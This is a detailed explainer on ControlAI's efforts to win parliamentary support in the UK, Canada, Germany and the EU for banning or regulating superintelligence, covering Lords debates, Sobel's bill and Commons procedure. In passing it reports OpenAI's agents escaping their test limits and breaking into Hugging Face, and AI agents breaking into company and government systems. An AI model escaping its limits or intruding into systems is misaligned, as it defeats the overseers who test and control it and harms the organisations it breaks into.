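In 2026 lgonza and a co-author published an evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. They wanted to know whether ControlAI had recruited parliamentarians unusually fast, and with unusually few staff, compared with other British campaigns. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group founded by some ControlAI staff that works with ControlAI. They disclosed this conflict of interest and let ControlAI comment on the draft before publication.

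They picked eight well-known and fairly successful campaigns, on subjects from climate change to Palestinian rights. For each, they estimated how many politicians signed up, how long that took and how many staff worked on Parliament. They also recorded the advantages each campaign started with, such as founders with political connections, celebrity backers or a sympathetic public, none of which ControlAI had.

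ControlAI gained 125 supporters in 16 months, or about 94 a year. Roughly three of its employees worked on UK parliamentarians, which gives 31 supporters per employee per year. The campaign closest to it in speed was the People's Pledge, which in 2011 signed up 87 MPs in about a year to demand a referendum on EU membership. Zero Hour, a small group that has promoted a climate and nature bill since 2020, won the support of 192 MPs and 54 peers in five and a half years, or about 45 a year.

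These comparisons favour ControlAI because its total includes 32 devolved members, while the People's Pledge total covers only MPs and Zero Hour's only MPs and peers. ControlAI recruited about 70 MPs and peers a year, still well ahead of Zero Hour. But it recruited only about 35 MPs a year, the same as Zero Hour and less than half as many as the People's Pledge. The evaluators also concluded that ControlAI got more endorsements per employee than Zero Hour. But they put Zero Hour's parliamentary staff at one or two people, which works out at 22 to 45 endorsements each, and ControlAI's figure of 31 falls within that range. Counting from the first briefings in September 2024 also lowers ControlAI's overall rate from 94 endorsements a year to about 75.

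ControlAI's subject was less familiar than climate change or Europe. Before its campaign, the evaluators could find only one sitting legislator anywhere, Ted Lieu, who had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. ControlAI also asked for a bigger commitment, because signing a statement by name commits a legislator more than joining a parliamentary group does. It was fast for a new organisation with an unfamiliar cause, but the figures don't show that its method was better than all the others.

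The evaluators admitted that they did not know how many of these politicians would have reached similar views anyway. They still thought ControlAI was clearly the main cause, because parliamentarians in no other country had acknowledged the danger so strongly. That is weak evidence, because the UK also hosted the first international AI safety summit, in 2023, has a government institute that tests frontier models, and elected a party that had promised binding rules. Some supporters had been interested for years. Clement-Jones had co-chaired a parliamentary group on AI for nine years, and Fairfax told the Lords that he had first spoken there about the danger in his twenties. In such cases, ControlAI may have prompted and helped with the speeches without causing the concern. Its influence is much more plausible for parliamentarians who had never heard of superintelligence before their briefing.

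A better test would have been to brief a randomly chosen half of MPs first and compare what the two halves said in Parliament over the following months. Campaigners who believe time is short would be reluctant to make half the MPs wait.

The evaluators recommended giving ControlAI more money, calling its work with lawmakers among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. But they compared staff numbers rather than budgets, and they measured signatures, which they acknowledged are far from legislation. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, one of the eight campaigns they examined, contributed to the Climate Change Act 2008, while ControlAI had two debates and an amendment that the Commons had not yet considered. ControlAI has since started similar work in other countries, including Canada and Germany.

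The evaluators also counted ministers' meetings, which may explain why support from backbenchers, members without government posts, had led to so little change. Ministers decide which bills get government time. Between late 2024 and late 2025, they had at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and about one with ControlAI, the evaluators found. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. But meeting companies is part of a minister's job, as the evaluators say, and ControlAI had concentrated on backbenchers.

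### What supporters did in the House of Lords

Peers raised superintelligence in two short debates and two question sessions between 8 January and 3 February 2026. Neither format ends in a vote, so peers could state their views without having to defeat the government.

Fairfax, a Conservative, opened the debate on 8 January and thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare. He said the head of MI5, the domestic security service, had warned about autonomous AI systems that might evade human control. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes the official record, he wanted the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in the UK and promote an international agreement to prohibit it. Another Conservative, Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park, suggested that the scarcity of machines for making advanced chips could help governments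 monitor the technology. Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle, a Green, was sceptical of the hype about human-level AI and more worried about relying on computer systems that a power cut could disable.

Lord Leong, replying for the government, said that most AI should be regulated at the point of use, so that the medicines regulator, for instance, deals with AI in healthcare. Clement-Jones asked whether that let the developers of general-purpose models escape regulation. Leong said the government was still working out the right level at which to regulate, and that in his personal view one AI bill could hardly cover everything. That last point did not address the request from ControlAI's supporters, who had asked only for rules on the most powerful systems.

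On 26 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked what plans the government had to regulate superintelligence. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a DSIT minister, replied that people still disagreed about how to define it and whether anyone could achieve it. In December she had written that the possibility "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). Clement-Jones quoted the manifesto promise and complained that after 18 months the government had published neither a consultation nor a draft law. Lloyd said that ministers do not speculate about legislation in future sessions (Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026)).

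Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a Conservative, proposed a commission on the ethics of superintelligence. She modelled it on Mary Warnock's inquiry into embryo research, which recommended in 1984 that scientists keep embryos for no more than 14 days, when they could keep them alive for only about two days. The precedent shows that a country can set a limit before anyone can reach it. But a limit on superintelligence would be harder to apply than a count of days, because there is no agreed way to tell how close an AI model is to superintelligence.

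### The case for and against a moratorium

Three days later Hunt opened a debate on an international moratorium, also with ControlAI's help. Of the ten peers who spoke before the minister, five wanted a moratorium or a prohibition: Hunt; the Liberal Democrats Lord Strasburger and Lord Clement-Jones; the Bishop of Hereford; and Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee, a former first minister of Northern Ireland who belongs to no party in the Lords. The other five doubted that this was possible or desirable. Four of the five in favour, and none of the doubters, appear on ControlAI's list of supporters.

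Hunt argued that each company was racing because its competitors were, so only an agreement covering all of them would let any of them slow down. He mentioned that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said at Davos the week before that he would support a pause if everyone else joined. He cited the nuclear agreement of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention in reply to those who thought a treaty unrealistic. Clement-Jones added the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which he said every country had signed within two years. It actually took until 2009 for every country to ratify it, though it began to work long before then.

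Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium would be highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because President Trump would not regulate AI and would probably obstruct others who tried. This is a serious problem for Hunt's argument, because the nuclear treaty he cited came about when the leaders of both superpowers wanted one.

Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservatives, said that superintelligence would take far fewer resources to build than nuclear weapons and be easier to hide. He feared that North Korea or al-Qaeda would build it first if the West restricted its own development, according to Parallel Parliament. He is probably wrong about hiding it for now, because training a frontier model takes so many chips and so much electricity, though better algorithms could make him right later. He also argued against a one-sided moratorium, although Hunt had proposed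 an international one. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher (a peer independent of the parties), called a moratorium unenforceable after discussing it with colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science and AI.

Several doubters still wanted new legal duties. Tarassenko asked for a consultation on regulating general-purpose AI, including whether to require companies to give the AI Security Institute access to their models, which it tests by voluntary agreement. Neville-Jones wanted companies to report what they were developing. Lord Patel, another crossbencher, preferred measured regulation alongside other countries. All three could probably have signed ControlAI's statement without changing their minds about a moratorium.

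Lloyd did not address the moratorium directly. She said the institute had tested more than 30 models and that the government was prepared to take further action, but she would not discuss legislation in advance. She mainly argued that Britain would be safest if it was competitive in developing and using AI. *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (Hersey, 2026) treats this as a dismissal of Hunt's request. A strong domestic industry could give Britain more influence over international standards, but it would not stop an American or Chinese company from training a dangerous model.

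Baroness Berger, a Labour peer, returned to the subject on 3 February, asking when the government expected superintelligence and when it would regulate. She also called for independent testing before and after release. Leong said some experts thought AI could surpass human abilities by 2030, and promised to legislate "where necessary", without stifling innovation. When Tarassenko asked for an expert commission, Leong said the AI Security Institute was already testing models against "clear red lines", including deception and the ability to copy themselves. With testing still voluntary, a developer would face no penalty for releasing a model that crossed one of those lines. By July, Berger was leading the push in Parliament with ControlAI, as Ahmed (2026) reported in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*.

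Viscount Colville of Culross, a crossbencher and ControlAI supporter, then asked whether the government might copy California and make developers publish an assessment of catastrophic risks before releasing a model. Leong agreed that "we must do more" and talked about investment in British AI companies and training 10 million people in AI skills (Parallel Parliament).

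## What has become of the UK bill to ban superintelligence?

The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill has not got past its first stage in the House of Commons. ControlAI drafted it, and Alex Sobel, the Labour MP behind the kill-switch amendment, introduced it on 8 September 2026. The government refused to support it. MPs had a chance to approve it in principle on 13 November, but they almost certainly neither debated nor voted on it. The bill can still be given another date before the parliamentary session ends, but it has almost no chance of becoming law without ministers' help.

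### What the bill would forbid

The campaign's own draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage the UK's security because it can neutralise, circumvent or otherwise defeat "relevant human authorities". These are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

The draft leaves open whether a system must be able to defeat all four or only one. If one is enough, a computer worm that adapts to defences, evades the police and shuts down a power grid might count as superintelligence, even if it could do nothing else. If it must defeat all four, the definition covers little except machines that could overthrow the state, and prosecutors would struggle to prove that a system had this ability before the system used it.

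The bill would make it a crime to intentionally or recklessly develop such a system or help develop one, or to intentionally deploy or operate one. A developer charged with intentional development could not defend itself by citing the benefits it had hoped for or a voluntary safety code it had followed.

The bill would also control three kinds of precursor:

| Precursor | What the draft names | Main rule | Penalty |
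|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power for AI | Suppliers record and report who uses it | Civil penalty in proportion to the failure |
| Skills | Hacking, harmful manipulation of people, acquiring money, developing weapons and other high-risk technology | Developers take precautions against "material" improvements | Fine that ministers would set |
| Accelerants | Automated AI research and development | Ban on intentional work towards it | Up to life in prison |

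A skill counts only if the AI system can use it with little or no meaningful human direction. The Home Secretary would have to specify all of these precursors in regulations and could add others.

Unlike Sanders and Casar's bill, Sobel's bill would not make it illegal to possess a model with a forbidden trait, so a company could keep running a model that already hacks well. Training a model to hack better would be risky, because the bill treats work designed to improve one of the listed skills as helping to develop superintelligence. Even an unplanned improvement could lead to a prosecution. The court would presume that a substantial risk had existed, and the outcome would depend on whether the company had taken that risk seriously enough.

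This would affect much ordinary AI development, since a model that gets better at programming usually gets better at finding ways into computers too. The draft addresses this by requiring developers to manage abilities that could carry over into a listed skill, but it makes no exception for defensive work. A British team that trained an agent to break into hospital networks in order to fix them would risk committing the same offence. So would government scientists, because the bill binds the Crown.

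The ban on automated research covers only AI systems that shape the aims or methods of AI research when no person has specified or approved those aims and methods before each important stage. A laboratory could therefore comply by having a researcher approve them before each of these stages.

### Inspectors, stop orders and life sentences

Under the draft, the Home Secretary would designate the largest suppliers of computing power. Each would keep a register of its customers, how much computing power they received and, as far as the supplier knew, what they wanted it for. The register would reveal a secretive developer mainly through the size of its order. The draft sets no compute threshold or cap. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report a suspicion that a customer was breaking the law, much as banks report suspected money laundering.

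Inspectors could enter business premises, copy records and test any AI system they found. They could also forbid the developer from watching or recording the tests. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has no such safeguard for tests on a developer's own computers.

The draft would give the Home Secretary two powers to stop work quickly. The first is a suspension notice, which requires a reasonable belief that someone has broken the rules or is likely to, and that continuing the work could contribute to superintelligence. The second is an emergency direction, which could apply to a company that had done nothing wrong if one of its models was close to a dangerous level of capability. A direction would last up to six months, and the Home Secretary could renew it after giving Parliament reasons. The draft provides no appeal against either, so a company would have to seek judicial review, which tests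 only whether a decision was lawful.

Individuals could go to prison for life, compared with a maximum of 20 years under Sanders and Casar's bill. Companies could be fined £18 million or 10 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, the same figures as in the Online Safety Act 2023. The court would also have to order the model's weights destroyed, unless investigators needed them as evidence.

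The maximum fine depends on the turnover of the "person" convicted, and a company's British subsidiary is a separate legal person. For a subsidiary with a turnover of £1 billion, the maximum would be £100 million, plus about £137,000 for each day the offence continued. A large American parent could afford that. Prosecutors could pursue the parent as well, but would have to show that it had directed or influenced the work in Britain.

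The offences apply only where a substantial part of the work takes place in the UK. Google DeepMind, headquartered in London, would be the most exposed of the leading developers. Training a model entirely in Texas would not be an offence, although later operating it in Britain might be.

The bill relies on diplomacy to prevent superintelligence from being developed outside Britain. The government would have to seek a worldwide ban with inspections, hold or co-host a ministerial meeting in each half of the year, and report annually on its efforts. It would also have to plan for superintelligence appearing in another country and rehearse those plans every six months. A court could order ministers to hold the meetings, but UK law can't compel other governments to agree to a ban.

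### Would a British ban achieve anything?

Sobel presented the bill to the Commons as a matter of national security and sovereignty. He told MPs that "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control". He compared such a system to a rogue power inside the country's data centres, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. "We need to take back control," he said, using the Brexit campaign's slogan, perhaps to appeal to Conservative MPs.

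Sobel had made a longer case in July, in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*. He argued that superintelligence would endanger the country that built it as much as any other, so no government could use it as a weapon. He said Britain was well placed to lead because it had hosted the first AI safety summit and would chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He also quoted Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientific officer at the AI Security Institute, who thinks the best plan is not to build superintelligence yet. Sobel conceded that his bill might not be enough to produce an international agreement.

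That concession matters because the bill would have a limited direct effect. Most frontier training happens abroad, and Google could respond by moving DeepMind's riskiest research to California. Britain would then lose jobs, tax revenue and some of its inside knowledge of the technology, while the world would face much the same danger. Supporters can reply that a country with few frontier developers can afford to go first, and that a working statute would give treaty negotiators something to copy. But the United States and China would have far more to give up than Britain does, which weakens this reply.

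### The September letter

On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham, the prime minister, asking him to back the bill. They also wanted him to use the G20 presidency to build "a coalition of the willing" and pursue an international agreement. According to Stan, the signatories include 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, as well as John McDonnell from the left of the Labour Party and the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith.

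In May, 93 members of the two Houses were backing ControlAI's milder statement on binding regulation. The request to support a ban drew only somewhat fewer names, which suggests that many supporters of regulation were ready to go further once they had a text and, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a reason to hurry. The former ministers' support carries weight because they know what it takes to put a policy into law, though they no longer decide which bills get time.

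The letter did not change the government's position. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) had already reported on 8 September that the government did not consider a ban the "right approach" but was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security.

### How the Commons stops a private member's bill

Sobel introduced the bill under the ten minute rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech asking the House for permission to bring in a bill. One opponent may speak for the same length of time. The slot comes before the main business of the day, when many MPs and journalists are present. UK Parliament's *Order Paper for Monday 26 October 2026* (2026), for instance, lists a ten minute rule motion on developers' contributions to infrastructure, with up to 20 minutes allotted, ahead of a government bill. MPs often let such motions through without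 a vote, because permission to introduce a bill commits nobody to supporting it.

At the next stage, second reading, MPs debate a bill's principles and decide whether it should proceed. Private members' bills normally have only 13 Fridays in a session for all their Commons stages. Many MPs are in their constituencies on most Fridays, and debate stops at 2.30 pm.

A private member's bill's chances depend largely on how it gets onto the Friday list. At the start of each session, 20 MPs win places in a ballot, and their bills have priority on the first seven Fridays. Most private members' bills that become law come from this group, usually with government support. Ten minute rule bills come after them, as do presentation bills, which an MP introduces without a speech. In some sessions no ten minute rule bill becomes law. A peer can introduce a bill in the House of Lords, where it is easier to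 get a debate, but the bill must then compete for the same Fridays in the Commons. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that members often introduce such bills to raise awareness of an issue.

A bill low on the list faces three obstacles:

- **Running out of time.** Opponents can keep talking about an earlier bill until 2.30. Supporters can force a vote to end the debate, but at least 100 MPs have to vote for it. Only 44 MPs were on ControlAI's public list of supporters in May.
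- **A single objection.** At 2.30 a clerk reads out the titles of the remaining bills. A bill can pass second reading at this point without debate, but if any MP shouts "Object", it has to wait for another Friday.
- **Money.** A bill that requires new public spending needs a separate resolution, which only a minister can propose. Sobel's inspectors and registers would cost money. In 2018 ministers withheld such a resolution from a bill on constituency boundaries that MPs had already approved in principle.

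An MP risks very little by objecting. On 4 July 2025, members stopped three bills in a row this way. One of them, a bill against lawsuits meant to silence critics, had to wait until December for its next chance. The official record, as republished by Parallel Parliament (2025), attributes each shout to "Hon. Members" without naming anyone. Government whips, who manage the party's votes, regularly object on ministers' behalf, so the government can stop a bill without defending its reasons in a debate or asking its own MPs to vote against it.

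Even first place in the ballot does not guarantee that a bill will become law. Kim Leadbeater came first in 2024, and the Commons passed her assisted dying bill in June 2025, but the session ended before it became law. The Institute for Government's *The public must be properly engaged before assisted dying legislation returns* argues that the subject deserves a better process than the private member's bill system. The same could be said of a bill that would create life sentences and let officials close down research. Careful scrutiny might well have fixed some of the faults in Sobel's text, such as a penalty clause in ControlAI's draft that refers to the wrong subsection, but the private member's bill procedure stops weak bills from getting that scrutiny.

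### What happened on 13 November

At least one other bill, introduced in July, had the same second reading date as Sobel's (UK Parliament, 2026).

There is no sign that MPs reached a decision on Sobel's bill. Ayes and Noes' *What did Parliament vote on this week?* lists no Commons votes after 11 November for that week. Six days later, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described a different debate as the first on that subject in the Commons chamber, which could hardly be true if MPs had just debated a ban on superintelligence.

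Most likely, the House ran out of time and a member objected, though Sobel may have postponed the bill himself. It is very unlikely that the bill passed without debate, because the government opposed it and a single MP's objection would have blocked it. Whether a member objected or Sobel postponed it, the bill remains among the session's unfinished business, and its supporters have no list of opponents to persuade.

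### Amending a government bill

An amendment to a government bill doesn't have to compete for debating time on Fridays, because ministers have already found time for the bill. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a cross-party group of MPs took this route with the kill-switch amendment, which they proposed on 18 March, six months before Sobel introduced the ban.

ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* presents the amendment's definition of superintelligence as possibly the first in law. The definition covers AI systems that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight "and upend international stability". A system would have to meet all three conditions, so the amendment would probably not cover the adaptive worm that Sobel's bill might cover. Sobel told The Telegraph that superintelligence beyond human control "could rival a nuclear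 strike in the harm it inflicts".

The amendment did not get through the Commons. In July, after MPs had finished their main debate on the cyber security bill, Sobel was encouraging the House of Lords to take the idea forward in the autumn. It has a better chance there because no party has a majority and peers can debate every amendment proposed. If they added a kill switch, though, the bill would return to the Commons, where the government could use its majority to remove it. Sobel's supporters would at least get a recorded vote, and ministers would have to explain why they did not want the power.

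### Lord Holmes's bills and Ben Lake's debate

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, had been trying to regulate AI by private member's bill since November 2023. He wanted a new authority to coordinate AI regulation across the economy, a broader aim than regulating frontier models. Opening the debate on his first bill in March 2024, he told peers that it was "time to legislate and to lead" (Hansard, *Second Reading*, 2024). The bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the general election that summer.

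He introduced it again in March 2025. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2025) lists no stage after its introduction, and the session has since ended. On 4 June 2026 he raised the subject again in a short debate on the case for a cross-sector AI bill (Parallel Parliament (2026)). In two years he went from a full debate on a bill to a question that could not lead to a vote. Sobel's approach differs in substance but has faced the same obstacle, which suggests that procedure matters at least as much as the strictness of the proposal.

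Backbenchers in the Commons also sought debating time that did not depend on a bill. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, secured a debate on AI safety in December 2025. It took place in Westminster Hall, a second debating room where MPs cannot vote on the topic, as Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025) explains.

Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP from west Wales, wanted a debate in the main chamber. Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, announced one for the evening of 26 October. But the order paper lists a debate on children in care for that evening, so Lake's probably did not go ahead then.

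Lake got his debate on 19 November, in time set aside for subjects that backbenchers choose. Beforehand, he called for binding rules on the most powerful systems, restrictions on "runaway machine intelligence", and British leadership of an international effort through the G20, citing recent cases of AI agents breaking into companies and government systems. Most such debates last a few hours and change no law, even when the House agrees to a motion. Lake's debate gave MPs who had never signed anything a chance to state a position, which helps campaigners see whom to approach next.

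### What select committees asked for

Committees of backbenchers can question ministers and companies at length, and the government is expected to reply to their reports, but the committees cannot make it act. On 4 September, four days before Sobel introduced his bill, the Commons science committee wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, to ask for an update after OpenAI's agents had escaped their test limits (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

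The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, questioned Google, Microsoft and Meta before it heard from Narayan. In September it called for a comprehensive AI bill and a new system of oversight in law because it found that existing laws could not deal with the risks, according to The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026). Its proposal is much closer to Holmes's bills than to Sobel's.

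The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee came closer to the concerns of Sobel's supporters in *Guardrails for Growth*, its report of 18 November, which called for a regulator with the power to halt models. The proposal resembles the emergency direction in Sobel's bill but leaves out the ban, the life sentences and the general freeze on dangerous skills. Because Labour MPs hold most of the seats on Commons committees, ministers will find this recommendation harder to dismiss than a private member's bill. The report's title is aimed at a government that talks about AI mainly in terms of growth.

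### What ministers have conceded and refused

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", but not a ban. Ministers can therefore reject Sobel's bill without breaking that promise. They have more trouble explaining why they have not introduced the promised regulation after more than two years.

Sobel blamed "competing priorities" in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). Ministers could have accepted his proposal at that point more easily. He wanted the AI Security Institute to regulate only the most powerful systems, leaving specialised AI alone. His 2026 bill instead gives the main powers to the Home Secretary, who could delegate enforcement to another public body.

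The government has instead planned a "regulation for growth Bill", meant to help the country benefit from AI. A minister told the Lords about it in July 2026 and cited the institute's work when discussing safeguards (Parallel Parliament). Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described the government as still struggling in October to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

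The government's position has changed a little since the summer. Narayan now attends Cabinet, so AI policy is represented where the government sets its priorities. Burnham has said, Davies reported, that Britain is "uniquely positioned" to broker international cooperation on AI, and the government has said it is looking at targeted measures on national security. None of this imposes a duty on developers. The government has refused to back a ban and has not committed to a date for the promised regulation.

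Parts of Sobel's bill would fit within a narrower law. It could require cloud companies to report very large customers, let the AI Security Institute test models without the developer watching, and give ministers the power to stop a dangerous system for six months, with a right of appeal. Such a law would keep the manifesto promise without having to define superintelligence, and would cover most of what the business committee wants. The government could pass it with its own majority, without needing one of the Fridays set aside for private members' bills.

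## Which lawmakers outside Westminster and Washington back limits?

Canada has the largest group. By June 2026, 33 of its MPs and senators had joined ControlAI in asking their government to negotiate an international ban on superintelligence. ControlAI's German campaign listed one supporter in April, but the Greens in the federal parliament have since asked for binding safety requirements. Two members of the European Parliament have backed international red lines. None of these appeals has led to a duty on any developer.

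### What the Canadians signed

ControlAI's Canadian statement defines superintelligence as Sobel's kill-switch amendment does. It makes protection from such systems a national security priority and asks Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime to prohibit their development. Ronald Reagan used that phrase about arms control with the Soviet Union, when inspectors from each side watched the other destroy its missiles. For AI, inspectors would presumably have to check chips and training runs, but the statement doesn't specify what they would check.

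The Canadians endorsed a much stricter rule than ControlAI's British supporters, who had asked only for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. But the British government could pass that regulation with its own majority, while a treaty depends on other countries. The Canadian statement doesn't ask for a domestic law or set a date.

Only nine MPs appear on the list by name. One of them, Martin Champoux, signed for all the MPs of the Bloc Québécois, a party that runs only in Quebec. The Bloc won 22 seats in 2025, but one of those members, Simon-Pierre Savard-Tremblay, now sits as an independent and signed separately. Champoux's entry therefore represents 21 people, nearly two-thirds of the 33.

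| Party | MPs elected in 2025 | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal (governing) | 169 | 3 |
| Conservative | 144 | 4 |
| Bloc Québécois | 22 | 22, including Savard-Tremblay |
| New Democratic | 7 | 0 |
| Green | 1 | 0 |

That makes 29 MPs, or 8 percent of the House of Commons, slightly more than ControlAI's share of the British Commons in May. Without the Bloc's collective signature, the share would be under 3 percent. A party that signs as a group may well vote as one, but its signature is weak evidence of how many of its members have thought about the subject. The Bloc also can't form a federal government, so it would never have to negotiate the treaty itself. The three Liberals, Judy Sgro, Jonathan Wilkinson and Steven Guilbeault, are all former ministers and were making a request of their own party's government.

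The other four supporters were senators. A slightly later list, in AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*, adds three more, Paulette Senior, Judy White and Jim Quinn, bringing the total to 36. Canadian senators are appointed and can serve until they are 75, so, like British peers, they do not need voters' support to keep their seats.

ControlAI recruited lawmakers in Canada through individual briefings, as it had in Britain. Samuel Buteau, who used to work with Yoshua Bengio at the Montreal research institute Mila, leads the effort and briefed 34 lawmakers in February 2026. ControlAI reports more than 120 briefings of MPs and senators in just over nine months. Even if every Bloc member counts, about 30 percent of that number signed, compared with nearly half of the politicians briefed in Britain who did not already support the campaign. The two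 rates aren't strictly comparable, but a request for a ban would probably put off some people who would have signed a request for regulation.

### Hearings in Ottawa

ControlAI (2026) says its work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. Many of the witnesses, who included Max Tegmark, David Krueger and Malo Bourgon of MIRI, were its staff or allies. The hearings gave members detailed proposals but are weaker evidence of what Canadian experts in general believe.

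Connor Leahy, ControlAI's US director, asked the Canadian House of Commons ethics committee for a ban on developing superintelligence in Canada, limits on its precursors, and an international agreement. He argued that superintelligence could overpower even Canada's national security apparatus, according to the House of Commons. The ban and the limits would need Canadian legislation, which the campaign statement does not mention.

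Canadian senators heard a similar argument in April 2026, when a witness told a Senate committee that the government should recognise superintelligence as a national and global threat and ban its development, both to protect democracy and to prevent extinction (The Wire Report, *Feds must ban development of superintelligence to prevent democratic erosion*, 2026). Leahy appeared before the transport and communications committee alongside Emily Laidlaw, a University of Calgary law professor who wanted Canada to update its laws to deal with AI (Senate of Canada record).

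Senator Rosemary Moodie also began an inquiry, which in the Canadian Senate is a debate that ends without a decision. On 9 June, one speaker discussed topics ranging from AI summaries of medical appointments to reports of AI firing missiles in Iran (Senate of Canada's *Need for Safe and Productive Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

### How the Canadian government has responded

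The government doesn't appear to have answered the statement directly. At a conference in Montreal in September, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, called the growing appetite for regulation a "good thing". Asked whether AI posed an existential risk, he replied, "We take all the risks seriously," and pointed to the $50 million that Canada's AI Safety Institute had received in the national AI strategy. He also announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to $300 million in LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, which is trying to develop a safer kind of AI. The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026) reports all of this and a proposal by the prime minister, Mark Carney, for a global "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board.

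The Financial Stability Board coordinates financial regulators, and its recommendations do not legally bind its members. A similar body for AI could agree on tests and share warnings, but it could not prohibit anything.

On 22 September Carney and the leaders of 19 other countries issued a statement at the UN asking member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and call governments together when AI crossed certain levels of capability. The proposal would provide much of what a "trust but verify" regime needs, without the ban. On the same day Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. According to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026), Solomon said Canada was working with its partners but suggested that it was not leading them. South Africa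 and Turkey also signed, which shows their governments' positions but not their parliaments'.

Canada still has no general AI law. Its last attempt, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended.

### Germany

ControlAI expanded in Germany and Canada at the same time, and by March 2026 it had briefed more than 100 lawmakers across the two countries. Its German campaign page was plainly unfinished in April. The page called protecting Germans a priority, but it asked Canada to negotiate the treaty and invited members of the House of Lords to sign. The only supporter listed was Matthias David Mieves, a Social Democrat in the Bundestag. Because the text was unfinished, his listing is evidence of sympathy with the campaign more than of agreement to particular terms.

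Mieves also wants Europe to build much more AI. He and his colleague Johannes Schätzl proposed raising a trillion euros of private capital to compete with the United States and China, according to osna.fm's *SPD Demands Trillion-Euro Private Capital to Build Europe’s AI Safety*. The proposal is compatible with his support for limits if the money pays for specialised or moderately capable systems, but not if European companies use it to catch up with OpenAI.

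After the summer's escapes, the Greens took the lead in the Bundestag by calling a topical debate on 25 September, a format that does not end in a vote. Speakers from several parties thanked them for it (Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026)). dpa-AFX's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026) reported that members of various parties wanted both more safety and more independence in AI. A month later the Greens asked the government to strengthen state oversight and push for binding safety requirements for powerful, increasingly autonomous systems (Bundestag's *Grüne fordern strengere Sicherheitsvorgaben für KI* (2026)). Their request is close to what ControlAI's British supporters signed and falls well short of a ban.

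In October, Germany's far-right AfD put written questions to the government about Anthropic's Mythos model and its ability to find flaws in software, according to the Bundestag's *AfD fragt nach Risiken und Grenzen großer KI-Sprachmodelle* (2026). Ministers must reply to such questions, but asking them doesn't commit the party to any limit.

The most detailed German proposal for a ban comes from the campaign group PauseAI Germany. *Internationales Abkommen für eine sichere und kontrollierbare Entwicklung fortgeschrittener KI-Systeme* (2026), an entry in the Bundestag's lobbying register, calls for a prohibition under international law that could be lifted once there is scientific consensus and public support, the conditions set out in the Statement on Superintelligence. Under the proposal, an agency like the UN's nuclear watchdog would approve training runs above technical thresholds, and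 Germany would argue for the agreement in the EU and the UN.

One possible reason for the lack of German signatures is that much of the public regards talk of superintelligence as Silicon Valley advertising. Fersen (2026), in *Die Verwechslung von Warnung und Werbung*, describes this attitude and objects that people who hold it repeat an argument that helps those who want to speed up AI. His explanation is plausible, but ControlAI had also been working in Germany for much less time than in Britain, and was still making its case for a ban in the German technology press in October (heise online's *KI-Update Deep-Dive* (2026)).

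### The European Parliament

Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, signed the September 2025 call for AI red lines. So did Sergey Lagodinsky, a German deputy leader of the Parliament's Green group. Red lines could rule out some of the abilities needed for superintelligence without banning it by name.

In October 2026 Lagodinsky was due to discuss national, European and international responses to autonomous AI with Rebecca Lenhard, the Bundestag Greens' spokeswoman on digital policy. Notz (2026) announced the event in *Online-Fachgespräch „KI außer Kontrolle?*, warning that politicians should rely neither on the industry's sales promises nor solely on dramatic scenarios.

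Normally only the European Commission can introduce EU legislation, but members of the European Parliament can amend and reject it. The EU also needs their consent for most of the international agreements it signs. This gives them more direct influence over a treaty than Canadian MPs have.

### The "London" demand of July 2026

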